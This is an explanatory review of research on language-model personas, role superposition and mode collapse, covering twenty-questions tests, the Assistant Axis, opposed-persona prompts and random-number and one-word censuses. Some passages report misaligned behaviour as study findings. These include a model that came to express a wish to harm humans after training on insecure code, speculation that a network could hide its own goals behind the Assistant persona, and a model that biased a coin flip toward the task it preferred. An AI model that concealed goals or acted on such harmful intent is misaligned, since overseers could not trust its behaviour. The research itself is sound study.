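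Yang and colleagues call the evidence on ambiguity exploratory. The signals change with the answers, but the tests that altered the heads used other prompts. Lexical task heads also account for only part of how a model represents a task. They are mostly different from the heads that produce function vectors, and function vectors are closely related to the task vectors in the work on mixed prompts.

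An experiment on code did produce a blend within an output. The researchers gave the model the start of a JavaScript function and inserted the average output of the heads associated with Python. At normal strength, the model wrote ordinary JavaScript. At six times that strength, it wrote a Python solution with every line marked as a JavaScript comment. At ten times, it repeated the word "Python". The commented-out solution had features of both languages, but the function would have done nothing because computers ignore comments. Such strong activation is artificial, and the experiment doesn't show that an ambiguous prompt could produce the same blend.

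## Prompts that leave the speaker open or assign two opposed roles

A prompt can leave open who is speaking as well as what to do. "I've had a long day" could open a nurse's diary, a scene in a film script or a message to a friend, and each speaker would continue differently. In this case, z in the mixture formula stands for a character instead of a task.

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) describe a chatbot in two ways. In the simpler description, it plays a single character. In the other, it maintains a *superposition* of characters, a probability distribution over all the characters that fit the text so far. A chatbot's context usually begins with hidden text describing a helpful assistant, with some sample dialogue. This makes helpful characters more probable, but the user's messages keep changing the probabilities. Love triangles are so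 common in fiction, for example, that a suitably prompted chatbot will play the rejected lover. Shanahan and colleagues compare the chatbot to a performer in improvised theatre, whose part takes shape during the performance.

### The twenty-questions test

Shanahan and colleagues explain the difference with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object without naming it, and then asks yes-or-no questions. A person would choose an object at the start. In their account, the chatbot chooses nothing and only gives answers that fit its earlier ones, so each answer rules out some objects. When the user gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits. If the user then regenerates that reply, sampling it again from the same conversation, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well.

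Without the regeneration step, a user could not tell whether the model had chosen an object, however many complete games they played. Suppose a player picks a dog in 50% of games, a sparrow in 30% and a car in 20%, and the opponent asks whether the object is alive. A person who has already chosen says yes in 80% of games, and so does a model that follows the mixture formula exactly without having chosen an object. A yes raises the dog's weight to 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%, so the model reveals a dog in 0.8 × 0.625 = 50% of games, just as the person does. But if the user regenerates the last reply after a yes, a person who chose a dog names a dog every time, while the model names a sparrow in 37.5% of the new replies.

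The test works because a chatbot normally carries only the text from one turn to the next. Two games with identical text therefore have identical probabilities for the next answer.

Shanahan and colleagues acknowledge that a chatbot could easily commit to an object by recording it in a hidden monologue, or in coded form in the visible conversation. They are mainly describing base models, and they take no position on whether the network represents the characters internally. They describe what a user will see when regenerating a response, but report no counts from an experiment.

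Getting different objects shows that the model had not settled on one, but getting the same object every time doesn't show that it had. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a cleaner version in which the model is supposed to secretly pick a number from 1 to 10. The sampler runs at temperature 0 until the user asks for the number, so every game is identical up to that point. Only the final answer is random, so any difference between answers must arise in that step. But if the model gives one number a probability of 95%, ten regenerated answers will all agree about 60% of the time, even though the model never made a choice.

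### Experiments with hidden choices

Related experiments have given messier results than the superposition account predicts. In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) told 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10. In separate conversations, they then asked whether it was 1, whether it was 2, and so on, with 200 trials for each number. If a model had chosen a number, its ten probabilities of saying yes would add up to 1.

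The rates of yes answers would also add up to 1 for an exact model that had chosen nothing, because it would answer yes to each number as often as it would have revealed that number. The sum therefore can't detect a hidden choice, but a sum far from 1 rules out both a fixed choice and an exact superposition. The sum was below 0.1 for 11 of the 17 models, which answered no to almost every number. One version of GPT-4o came close to 1, at 1.085, and answered yes to 7 in about 60% of trials. But its sum was 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and 0.08 when it was 1 to 20, so the result for ten numbers was probably a coincidence. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models respond to how likely a guess is to be right. A guess at a number from 1 to 10 is usually wrong, so "no" is the more likely answer to each one.

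A second game tested whether answers stayed consistent. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, both released in 2024, were told to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing its size, weight, density or hardness with those of other objects. GPT-4o mini contradicted itself in all 200 games, after 41 questions on average, and GPT-4o did so in 173 of 200. If a model answers that its object is heavier than an elephant and later that it is lighter than a cat, its answers fit two different objects, and the conversation as a whole is a blend, like "Yes mate".

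Huang and colleagues attribute these contradictions mainly to the lack of a fixed choice, but their control test suggests other causes too. When they told GPT-4o which object to use at every step and gave it the correct rankings, the share of games without a contradiction rose only from 13.5% to 27.5%.

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment closer to the regeneration test in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*. A model hosted a game of Hangman, so it had to choose a secret word and reveal the positions of correctly guessed letters. At a chosen point, a program copied the conversation into several branches. In one, it asked the model for the word. In each of the others, it asked whether the secret was a particular word that fitted the letters so far. A model passed only if it confirmed the word it had revealed in the first branch and rejected all the others. In a similar test, the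 model played a patient with a hidden illness.

Standard chat models failed regardless of size, and so did systems that retrieve notes from a long-term memory. Models that could keep private notes between turns became consistent. Reasoning models can choose a word in their hidden reasoning, but standard chat interfaces discard that reasoning after each turn. But a failure doesn't always indicate a superposition. With twenty equally likely words, an exact model would confirm each one in 5% of branches, so a model that confirms most of them may just tend to answer yes.

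Baldelli and colleagues also offer a proof that a model without private memory cannot both keep the word open in the visible text and answer consistently with a fixed word. If two words fit the conversation but require different answers to the next guess, the model's answer probabilities are the same whichever word is the secret, so they can't be right for both. The proof assumes that the secret could be either word, so it doesn't apply to a model that uses the same word in every game. A model with complete mode collapse would therefore appear to have a reliable memory in this test.

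Consistent answers alone are also weak evidence that a model has made a choice. *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (2025) includes a game of twenty questions in which the model loses as soon as it contradicts itself. The simulated user sometimes tests for contradictions by asking questions whose answers are already settled. A model could win without ever choosing a word, by checking each reply against its earlier ones.

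### The persona selection model

Most users of an assistant don't say who should answer them, yet the same helpful persona usually replies. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) attributes this to how developers build assistants. The account comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and builds on earlier work by Shanahan and colleagues, among others.

To predict stories, speeches and forum threads, a base model must learn how people and characters of many kinds behave. Pretraining, the initial training on text, therefore gives it a large range of personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems from fiction. A base model can already act as a rudimentary assistant if its prompt is written as a dialogue with a helpful character. Post-training then refines the model's representation of that character, which Marks and colleagues call the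 Assistant.

On this view, each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. By Bayes' rule, the example shifts weight toward the characters most likely to give that reply, just as each new word in a text shifts weight between patterns. Suppose the model gives 99% weight to a careful programmer, who leaves a security hole in 1% of answers, and 1% to a malicious one, who leaves one in 50%. One training example with a security hole raises the malicious programmer's weight to 34%, and a second raises it to 96%. If the user had asked for insecure code and both programmers were equally likely to comply, the examples would not change the weights.

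Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and in unrelated conversations it then expressed a wish to harm humans. Training on the same answers did not cause this wider change when the training prompts explicitly requested insecure code. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German, without any examples of it doing so. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German.

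Marks and colleagues also draw on work by Wang and colleagues, who found a feature, or pattern of internal activity, that strongly controlled GPT-4o's harmful behaviour after this kind of training. The same feature was active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters. This suggests that the training strengthened an existing kind of character instead of creating harmful behaviour from nothing.

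The Assistant need not match any single character from pretraining, though. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, running a vending-machine business, told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a blazer and tie. Marks and colleagues think the model draws on human personas when it simulates the Assistant. These replies are blends because they attribute a human body or ancestry to an AI assistant. They may also be typical of a composite character that training has produced, in which case the model is following one pattern correctly.

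When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 said no and then, in the same reply, said the sum was correct. Marks and colleagues suspect that the model combines two incompatible ideas of the Assistant, one that says no to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic and one that is helpful and knowledgeable. If so, conflicting expectations about a single character caused a blend within one output. But a bias toward "no" as the first word, followed by a correction, would produce the same text.

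Marks and colleagues treat many odd mistakes as failures to simulate the Assistant accurately. This is reasonable, but it makes their account hard to refute, because when a reply fits no plausible character, they can attribute it to the network's limited ability.

### How much personas explain

Marks and colleagues are unsure how completely the Assistant's character explains an AI assistant's behaviour. At one extreme, the network is only a simulator, and all goal-directed behaviour comes from the characters. At the other, the network has goals of its own and uses the Assistant as a mask. An intermediate possibility is a "router", a simple mechanism that switches between personas.

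They illustrate the router with a model that has to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model could simulate a dishonest character who knows the results and hides them. With a router, it could instead simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and switch to Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020, whenever someone mentions those Olympics. The replies could be the same, but no character would be lying in the second case. Because the prompt determines the persona instead of chance, repeated runs of the same question would all use the same persona.

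One experiment tested whether the Assistant's preferences affect text that the Assistant isn't supposed to be writing. The researchers wrote a user message that promised one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip, and cut it off just before the result. Heads led to a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to prefer, and tails to a harmful one. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, it favoured the result that led to the preferred task, while its base model usually gave both results about the same probability.

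This is evidence against the strict view that a post-trained model only predicts text. A pure predictor should treat the coin as fair, although stories with happy endings might bias its prediction somewhat. Marks and colleagues offer several explanations, including that the network itself has acquired preferences, or that the Assistant's traits leak into other characters. If the traits do leak, the user's voice would carry some of them, which is another form of blending.

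### An internal direction for the Assistant

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the Assistant in the internal numbers of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They extracted a direction for each role as follows:

1. They listed 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and wrote five prompts for each.
2. Each model answered 240 questions under every prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per role. They also collected answers from the model as its ordinary self.
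3. Another model judged whether each answer fully adopted the role, partly adopted it while still identifying as an AI, or didn't adopt it.
4. They averaged the network's internal numbers over the answers that adopted the role, separately for full and partial adoption. Each average is a role vector.
5. They used principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most.

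The leading direction was very similar in all three models. Ghosts, bards and tricksters were at one end, and consultants, reviewers and analysts were at the other. The ordinary Assistant was almost at the edge, beside the professional roles, but near the middle on the other main directions. Lu and colleagues then defined the *Assistant Axis* as the average for the ordinary Assistant minus the average for all fully adopted roles. This axis was close to the leading direction.

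They next looked for the axis in base models. When the base version of Gemma processed the same answers, its main directions were nearly identical to those of the post-trained version. They also steered two base models toward the Assistant end by adding a multiple of the axis to the network's internal numbers. When the steered models continued openings such as "My job is to", they described more therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals, and fewer people with a religious purpose. The axis therefore seems to exist before post-training, when it represents helpful humans, and post-training seems to add associations such as being an AI. Marks and colleagues cite this result in support of persona selection, but the two papers are not independent because Lindsey co-wrote both.

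Lu and colleagues also steered post-trained models away from the Assistant while prompting them with 50 professional roles. Without steering, the models would normally adopt these roles but still call themselves AI. For example, an unsteered Qwen prompted to act as an economist said it came from Alibaba's laboratory. After moderate steering, it said it was born in São Paulo. Qwen tended to invent human lives, Gemma preferred nonhuman identities, and Llama did both about equally often. With strong steering, the models often wrote in a mystical or theatrical style regardless of the assigned role.

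These experiments contain several of the outcomes at once. An answer that gives legal advice as a lawyer but says it comes from a language model is a blend. After moderate steering, some answers came from a human character and others from the Assistant. This looks like a mixture across samples, but the figures combine many roles and questions, so each prompt might have produced the same persona every time. The role vectors are averages over many answers, so a vector halfway between two personas could come from blended answers or from equal numbers of answers from each persona.

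### Inferring a persona from context

The same axis can track how a persona changes during a conversation. Lu and colleagues had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed near the Assistant end when discussing code or writing. They moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, although nobody had asked them to change character.

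The latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in a reply's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the change from the previous reply. This fits a model that infers a suitable persona anew at each turn better than one whose character drifts steadily. The evidence is indirect, because each user message also reflects the conversation before it.

Lu and colleagues limited this movement with a method called activation capping, which pushed an internal state back to a minimum value on the axis when it moved too far from the Assistant end. The rate of harmful answers to prompts that assigned a harmful persona fell by nearly 60%, without a drop in overall performance on four tests of ability. Position on the axis influences which behaviour appears, but it doesn't determine the persona. Angels and demons were about equally far from the Assistant, but demons gave more harmful answers.

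A user can also supply a detailed backstory and still get a generic character. In *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement*, Chu, Pong and colleagues (2026) studied people whose opinions seem unusual for their background, such as a climate activist who opposes phasing out coal out of concern for the power grid. They gave backstories based on American survey respondents to models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and asked the models to predict the respondents' answers. With the backstory alone, the models averaged only 27% to 29% accuracy. The researchers' training method raised this to 38% to 41%.

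Chu and colleagues describe the generic answers as mode collapse. But they define an unusual opinion as one with a low probability given the backstory, and they score only the model's most probable answer. A minority opinion therefore never appears, as with greedy decoding, even if the model gives it the right probability.

### Two models trained to stop calling themselves AI

Removing the Assistant's identity without specifying a replacement shows more directly which other personas a model favours. *What am I, if not an AI?*, a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes such an experiment, which trained Mistral 7B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 200 prompts about their identity. A judge model scored the answers, with 60% of the reward for not identifying as an AI, 20% for being engaging and 20% for having a coherent identity.

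Mistral converged on one persona, a Catholic American woman, in most runs. Her name and sometimes her country of origin varied at higher temperatures. Llama produced a wider range of people, mostly rural and working-class Americans. The same reward led to near-collapse in Mistral and a mixture across samples in Llama.

How much Llama's answers varied also depended on the question. When asked what it was, it described different people in different runs, but when asked about an ordinary day, it was consistently a park ranger called Emily. When asked what they were if not human, Mistral always claimed to be a house cat, while Llama named various wild animals. A count based on a single question could therefore put Llama in either category.

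The experiment doesn't show that these characters already existed beneath the Assistant persona. The models gave flat denials instead of life stories until the author had the judge reward engaging answers, so some of the biographical detail may be a product of that reward. The repeated persona could also depend on chance events in training, and another training run might produce a different one.

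The trained models also answered political questions more directly than the originals, and their answers were more progressive on most topics. This fits poorly with the idea that a model adopts a whole character, because rural working-class Americans tend to be more conservative. The models may have combined a new biography with opinions from their earlier training.

### Two opposed roles with equal authority

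A prompt can also name two speakers and ask for both. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) wrote system prompts (the instructions that precede a conversation) that assigned two opposed personas and gave no rule for choosing between them. The eight pairs included buyer and seller, and conservative and progressive. For each pair, five small or mid-sized models answered 20 questions, ten designed to favour each side. Every model answered each prompt three times at a temperature of 0.7.

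Lee and colleagues presented the two personas in three ways and varied which persona came first. One prompt stated that the model was both personas. Another described them under separate headings and instructed the model to answer from a single combined identity. The third combined both sets of traits in one description without naming the roles.

A judge model, DeepSeek-v3.2, labelled the form of each answer. In 45% of answers, one persona dominated. Another 30% were compromises that combined both personas in one position, 23% presented the two sides separately, and 2% were refusals. Compromises and separated answers both count as blends, but a separated answer shows the reader what each persona would say, while a compromise may match neither.

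All three prompts also instructed the model to respond as one person with both sets of traits, so a compromise could be a faithful answer. The result doesn't show that a model would blend a buyer and a seller if the prompt merely left the speaker unspecified.

The judge separately gave each answer a stance score from −2 (full agreement with persona A) to +2 (full agreement with persona B). Lee and colleagues checked the scale by assigning each persona alone. Average scores for the two personas differed by 2.58 to 3.76 points, depending on the pair, so the models did adopt opposed positions when they had only one role.

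Of the 4,348 compromises, 35% were off the midpoint. The table shows how this varied.

| Persona A / persona B | Compromises | At the midpoint | Closer to A | Closer to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful / cautious | 752 | 66% | 15% | 19% |
| Quantitative / plain-speaking | 954 | 53% | 2% | 45% |
| Buyer / seller | 136 | 30% | 62% | 7% |
| Affirming / challenging | 637 | 72% | 17% | 11% |
| Risk-seeking / risk-averse | 660 | 75% | 22% | 3% |
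| Conservative / progressive | 493 | 76% | 3% | 21% |
| Deontologist / utilitarian | 282 | 46% | 22% | 32% |
| Introvert / extravert | 434 | 76% | 12% | 12% |

Across all pairs, persona A and persona B dominated about equally often, but in some pairs one persona dominated far more often than the other. The buyer, for example, dominated in 48% of answers and the seller in only 14%. The average stance for this pair also depended on order. It was −0.99 when the buyer came first and −0.17 when the seller did, although order had little effect across all pairs together.

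Lee and colleagues call their main finding *silent arbitration*, because the models often chose between the two personas without telling the user that the personas conflicted. When asked directly whether the personas were compatible, the models acknowledged a conflict in 72% of answers. In ordinary tasks, they explicitly declared a conflict in only 22%, mentioned some tension in another 36%, and mentioned none in 42%.

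The gap between 72% and 22% is partly due to different definitions. The direct check counted any answer that described the roles as in tension, while the 22% for ordinary tasks covers only answers that described the two sides as conflicting or impossible to satisfy together. Including answers that mentioned a tension raises the 22% to 58%. The direct question also draws attention to a conflict that may not matter for every task.

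The way a prompt presented the personas had a large effect on the form of the answer. Lee and colleagues measured this effect as the total variation distance between the distributions of answer labels, such as dominance and compromise. The distance averaged 0.283 between the three presentations and 0.032 between paraphrases of one of them. Describing the personas separately led to more separated answers, and describing them together led to more dominance. The paraphrases changed only the phrase that joined the two roles, a much smaller edit than a change in presentation, so the ratio of about nine to one would probably shrink with freer paraphrases.

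The average stance changed much less than the form. A prompt can therefore make an answer look more balanced without moving its overall position.

### What the judge and the pooled runs leave uncertain

All of these percentages depend on how a model classified the answers. Lee and colleagues compared five judge models on 120 answers and chose DeepSeek-v3.2 because its labels were close to the majority's. Closeness to the majority shows only that the models agree, and they could share the same errors. Agreement among the judges, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect), averaged 0.84 for stance but only 0.62 for the form of the answer. One judge labelled 47% of the sample as separated answers, while the others labelled 18% to 24% that way.

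The shares of dominance, compromise and separation hardly changed when a second judge, GLM-5.2, labelled the full set. But GLM-5.2 labelled 54% of compromises as off the midpoint, compared with DeepSeek's 35%. The evidence that some compromises fall closer to one side is therefore stronger than the evidence for how often they do.

For two pairs, Lee and colleagues could also check the lean without a judge. Answers from the quantitative persona alone had 12 to 19 digits per 100 words, while those from the plain-speaking persona alone had fewer than 3. Many answers to prompts with both personas had far fewer digits than answers from the quantitative persona alone, which supports the judge's finding of a lean toward plain language. Prices in the answers also supported the finding of a lean toward the buyer.

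The results still don't separate selection from a mixture across samples, because the reported rates pool the three runs of each prompt. A model that always favours the buyer on half the questions and the seller on the other half would have the same pooled results as a model that chooses between them at random, with equal probability, on every run. Comparing the runs of each prompt would distinguish the two, since all three runs would agree on every question for the first model but on only 25% of questions for the second.

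## Open-ended questions that keep getting the same answer

Running the same prompt repeatedly also reveals mode collapse in assistants. A researcher writing as janus described it in a November 2022 LessWrong post that compared the base model davinci with the instruction-tuned text-davinci-002. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) calls this post the earliest account of mode collapse in post-trained language models.

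When asked "Are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 replied in almost the same words each time, even at temperature 1, that there was no one answer and that individuals had to decide for themselves. It often gave the next token a probability above 99%. davinci's replies varied widely. text-davinci-002 gave nearly the same reply to "Are AIs real?", so it might have learned a stock answer to controversial questions and applied it too broadly. That probably doesn't explain why it also kept ending a comic story about a chatbot's lawyer with the narrator walking out, since its training examples are unlikely to have taught it that ending.

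janus also asked the models for a random integer between 0 and 100. davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. To check whether text-davinci-002 was only imitating people's favourite numbers, janus wrote prompts in which someone reports the roll of a fair die. The model still favoured one result, usually the highest.

### Rewording and temperature

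Small changes to the random-number prompt rarely changed text-davinci-002's most likely number, though they could reorder the others. Entirely different prompts often did change it, usually to 33 or 42, and its probability ranged from about 10% to 70%. The bias nearly disappeared when the prompt looked like a Python session about to print a random integer, and text-davinci-002's distribution was then flatter than davinci's. Putting the same code inside a chat reduced the bias much less. So the model could still produce a spread of numbers, but not in the format most users would choose.

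janus also edited the reply about bugs partway through and let the model continue. After several such edits, the reply returned to the same final sentence, sometimes word for word. janus called these endings attractors and found none like them in the base model, even at low temperatures.

Raising the temperature did not bring back the missing answers. At 1.4 the replies barely changed. At 1.9 they soon turned into nonsense, but they followed the usual reply until then. To see how this can happen, suppose the usual next token has a probability of 99%, ten sensible alternatives have about 0.1% each, and 50,000 unsuitable tokens share 0.001%.

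| Temperature | Usual token | Ten sensible alternatives | Unsuitable tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1% | 0.001% |
| 1.4 | 93% | 7% | 0.6% |
| 1.9 | 60% | 16% | 24% |

At a temperature of 1.9, about 93% of ten-token passages would contain at least one unsuitable token. Raising the temperature makes the suitable alternatives more likely, but the total probability of unsuitable tokens grows faster because there are so many more of them. A higher temperature did even out Llama's choices among US states, though it also produced more invalid answers. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a short note on the writer Gwern's website, therefore makes too strong a general claim when it calls temperature useless in collapsed models.

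### A correction about the training method

janus first attributed the collapse to *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the language model then trains to produce answers that this reward model scores highly.

An anecdote from OpenAI made the explanation plausible. Paul Christiano, who had worked there, told janus about a GPT model that researchers had accidentally trained too hard on a reward for positive sentiment. Whatever story a prompt began, the model's continuation ended at a wedding party. The plot usually led there smoothly, but at least once the model broke off the story and started an unrelated one about a wedding. The reward model probably classified weddings as happy with more confidence than it did other events, so a wedding scored best after any opening. The account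 is second-hand and includes no counts, and the researchers tried only prompts from a fiction dataset. It also describes a more complete collapse than janus saw in text-davinci-002, which had different stock replies for different kinds of prompt.

text-davinci-002 then turned out not to be an RLHF model. OpenAI had fine-tuned it on answers written by people and on model outputs that human raters had given the top score of 7 out of 7. In this method, *supervised fine-tuning*, a model learns to predict example answers, much as it learned to predict text in pretraining. The collapse could still have come from RLHF indirectly, because the highly rated outputs came from earlier models, mostly post-trained ones, and OpenAI had not said how it trained them. davinci was probably also the wrong base model for the comparison. OpenAI more likely built text-davinci-002 on code-davinci-002, although that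 model's random numbers were very similar to davinci's.

### Whether RLHF narrows output more than fine-tuning

*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, compared code-davinci-002 and text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. On janus's first random-number prompt, text-davinci-003 did not collapse to 97. Across two prompts from janus and two that imitated computer sessions, the base model, code-davinci-002, did not consistently have the highest entropy. The story about the lawyer does not clearly show an effect of post-training either. At a temperature of 0.3, the narrator left in six of ten continuations from davinci, also a base model, and three of the other four got stuck repeating the same few lines.

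Conjecture suggested that RLHF might protect variety. Unlike ordinary fine-tuning, RLHF usually includes a penalty on the KL divergence from the original model, which limits how far the entropy can fall. But Conjecture conceded that this limit may be too loose to matter in practice.

Readers objected to both the evidence and the conclusion. Conjecture acknowledged in an update that OpenAI's GPT-4 report, published after the post was written, showed that RLHF had made that model less well calibrated and lowered its entropy on test questions. One commenter found that text-davinci-003 wrote far more repetitive poetry than text-davinci-002, with sentimental verse on every subject.

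The same commenter pointed out that next-token entropy measures variety of wording and can miss variety of content. Suppose a model writes 200-word stories, choosing between two equally likely words at every step. Its next-token entropy is 0.69 nats throughout, and it can write 2²⁰⁰ different stories. If they all end at a wedding party, the effective support size for endings is still one. Conjecture's test is therefore reasonable evidence about random numbers, where the next token is most of the answer, but weak evidence about stories and poems. The researcher behind the post had also tried comparing embeddings of whole replies, but gave up because similar replies had embeddings that were far apart.

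### When a single answer is better

One commenter replying to janus questioned whether text-davinci-002's consistency was a fault, arguing that an assistant should give the best answer it can rather than sample from everything people might write. On this view, a model that gives a statement an 80% probability of being true should say "probably" in every run, instead of "yes" in 80% of runs and "no" in 20%.

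Giving the same answer every time can be more accurate than varying it. If 80% of statements of a certain kind are true, a model that picks "yes" and "no" at random in those proportions is right 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time, while one that always says "yes" is right 80% of the time. Answering "probably" also tells the user that the statement might be false.

But the same commenter expected text-davinci-002 to say "yes" every time, because it wasn't competent enough to say "probably" reliably. The user then can't see the uncertainty. A single best answer also doesn't help someone who wants ten ideas to choose from, or a program that samples several solutions and takes a majority vote. *Generative AI mode collapse* adds that researchers who use a model to simulate a population need its answers to include the 20% who would say "no".

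Random numbers are another exception, since no single number can represent an even spread. RLHF makes such a spread hard to learn because the reward model scores each answer separately, so an answer's score can't depend on how often the language model gives it.

### Random numbers, games and poems

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, tested models with better-documented training on tasks that require unpredictable answers. They compared the base model Llama 3.1, at 8 and 70 billion parameters, with four post-trained versions: Meta's Llama-Instruct and three models from Tulu 3, an open training recipe. Tulu-SFT had only supervised fine-tuning. Tulu-DPO used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Tulu-Full combined both methods with reinforcement learning.

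Each model gave 1,500 valid answers to a request for an integer drawn uniformly from 0 to 10. The post-trained versions favoured 7, and Llama-Instruct gave it most of the time. The base model's most common answer was also 7, but by a much smaller margin. On a chi-squared measure, the post-trained models were roughly ten or more times as far from uniform as the base model. Because the prompt asked for a uniform draw, a human-like preference for 7 counts as an error. Every 70B model was further from uniform than its 8B counterpart.

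When the models wrote ten numbers in one reply, the overall frequencies became much more even. At 70B, three of the four post-trained versions were closer to uniform than the base model. But they achieved this partly by avoiding repeats, which the overall frequencies don't show. Ten fair draws from eleven numbers contain about three repeats on average, and only about 0.15% of such sequences have none. The base model most often produced three repeats, while every post-trained version most often produced none.

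West and Potts also had the models play two games against a program that could read their next-move probabilities. In rock-paper-scissors, the program played whatever beat the model's most likely move. In hide-and-seek, it searched the model's most likely hiding place. The table shows the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

| Model | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
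|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tulu-SFT | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tulu-DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu-Full | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

The base models were the hardest to predict in both games, though their play was far from random. Tulu-SFT was usually the second hardest, so in these models the training stages after supervised fine-tuning made play more predictable than supervised fine-tuning alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the post-trained models were also more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss.

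In the last test, people judged four poetry contests, each on a different subject and with five poems each from the 70B base model, Llama-Instruct and Tulu-Full. The base model wrote the most original poem in all four contests but never the most pleasant, and it won only one contest on overall preference. The judges' preferences correlated weakly with pleasantness (0.34) and hardly at all with originality (−0.08), which suggests that training on human preferences rewards familiar writing. However, there were only four contests, and each result depends on a single winning poem.

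### Similar answers from many models

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied requests from real users instead of artificial tasks like numbers and short poems. They selected 26,070 open-ended queries from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. For 100 of these, they collected 50 answers from each of more than 70 models, using top-p sampling at a temperature of 1. They report 25 of the models in detail.

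The answers were compared by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is 1 for identical answers. The average similarity between one model's answers to the same query exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page. Min-p sampling at a temperature of 2, which should increase variety, still left 61.2% of pairs above 0.8.

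In one well-known example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time. The 1,250 answers formed two visible groups on a two-dimensional map of their embeddings. Metaphors in the larger group compared time to a river, and those in the smaller group compared it to a weaver.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) questioned what a similarity of 0.8 means. Answers to unrelated queries have a similarity of about 0.1, but two answers to the same query share a subject and usually a format, even if their ideas differ. They therefore compared answers to the same query that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the repetition is real,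 but the scores also partly reflect the shared topic. Jiang and colleagues describe the similarity of unrelated answers as only a reference for the scale.

Schaeffer and colleagues also had a language model label what each metaphor compared time to, without using embeddings. In 750 new answers from 15 models, 80.5% used a river and 13.6% a weaver. In 2,150 answers that Jiang and colleagues had collected, 90.2% used a river and only 3.3% anything to do with weaving. The answers therefore had one dominant mode and a long tail of rare ones, rather than the two modes that seemed to appear on the map. The evidence that answers are concentrated still holds.

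It is harder to tell whether the concentration is excessive. People have also compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither paper includes human answers to the same prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online but suspected that language models had written most of them.

Their test of rewording shows another weakness of embeddings. When they told the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the effective number of directions in which the embeddings varied within each model rose from 17.4 to 28.9. The effective number of distinct ideas within each model rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could have been chance, although the most common idea fell from 48% of the answers that could be classified to about 35%. Much of the gain in the embeddings may therefore have come from more varied wording.

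### One-word answers from 105 models

Parikh used 96 prompts, nearly all of the form "Name a tree", and asked for one-word answers, which leave no room for differences in wording. The first two versions of the census, in July 2026, covered 44 models and 31 prompts. The October version covers 105 models, with eight runs of each prompt at a requested temperature of 1, and compares answers by exact match.

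Oak made up 95% of the trees named, hammer 95% of the tools and rose 92% of the flowers. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of responses, and the median share of the top answer was 58%. When the prompt was only "Pick a word", 46% of the answers were "serendipity".

These shares combine all models' answers, but most individual models also varied little across runs. Claude Opus 4.5, whose answers were the most conventional, averaged about 1.2 different answers in eight runs, and GPT-6 Astra averaged about 1.6. Phi-4, the least conventional, averaged about five.

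Parikh tested whether the models were simply choosing common words. The top answer was the most frequent word in only 14 of the 96 categories. Sampling from the same answers in proportion to word frequency would have given the top answer an average share of 12%, but its actual average was 63%. The one-word limit did not cause the pattern either, because oak was just as dominant when the models could answer at any length.

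The census also has a human comparison, which *Artificial Hivemind* lacked. Across 20 categories that overlap with a published psychology study, the top answer averaged 69% of the models' answers and 36% of people's first answers. Only 31% of people named an oak when asked for a tree. Orange was the first fruit for 14% of people but made up only 3 of the models' 828 answers. The comparison is loose, because the participants were American students in about 2004 listing as many examples as they could. People were far more uniform in one category, countries, where 66% named the United States.

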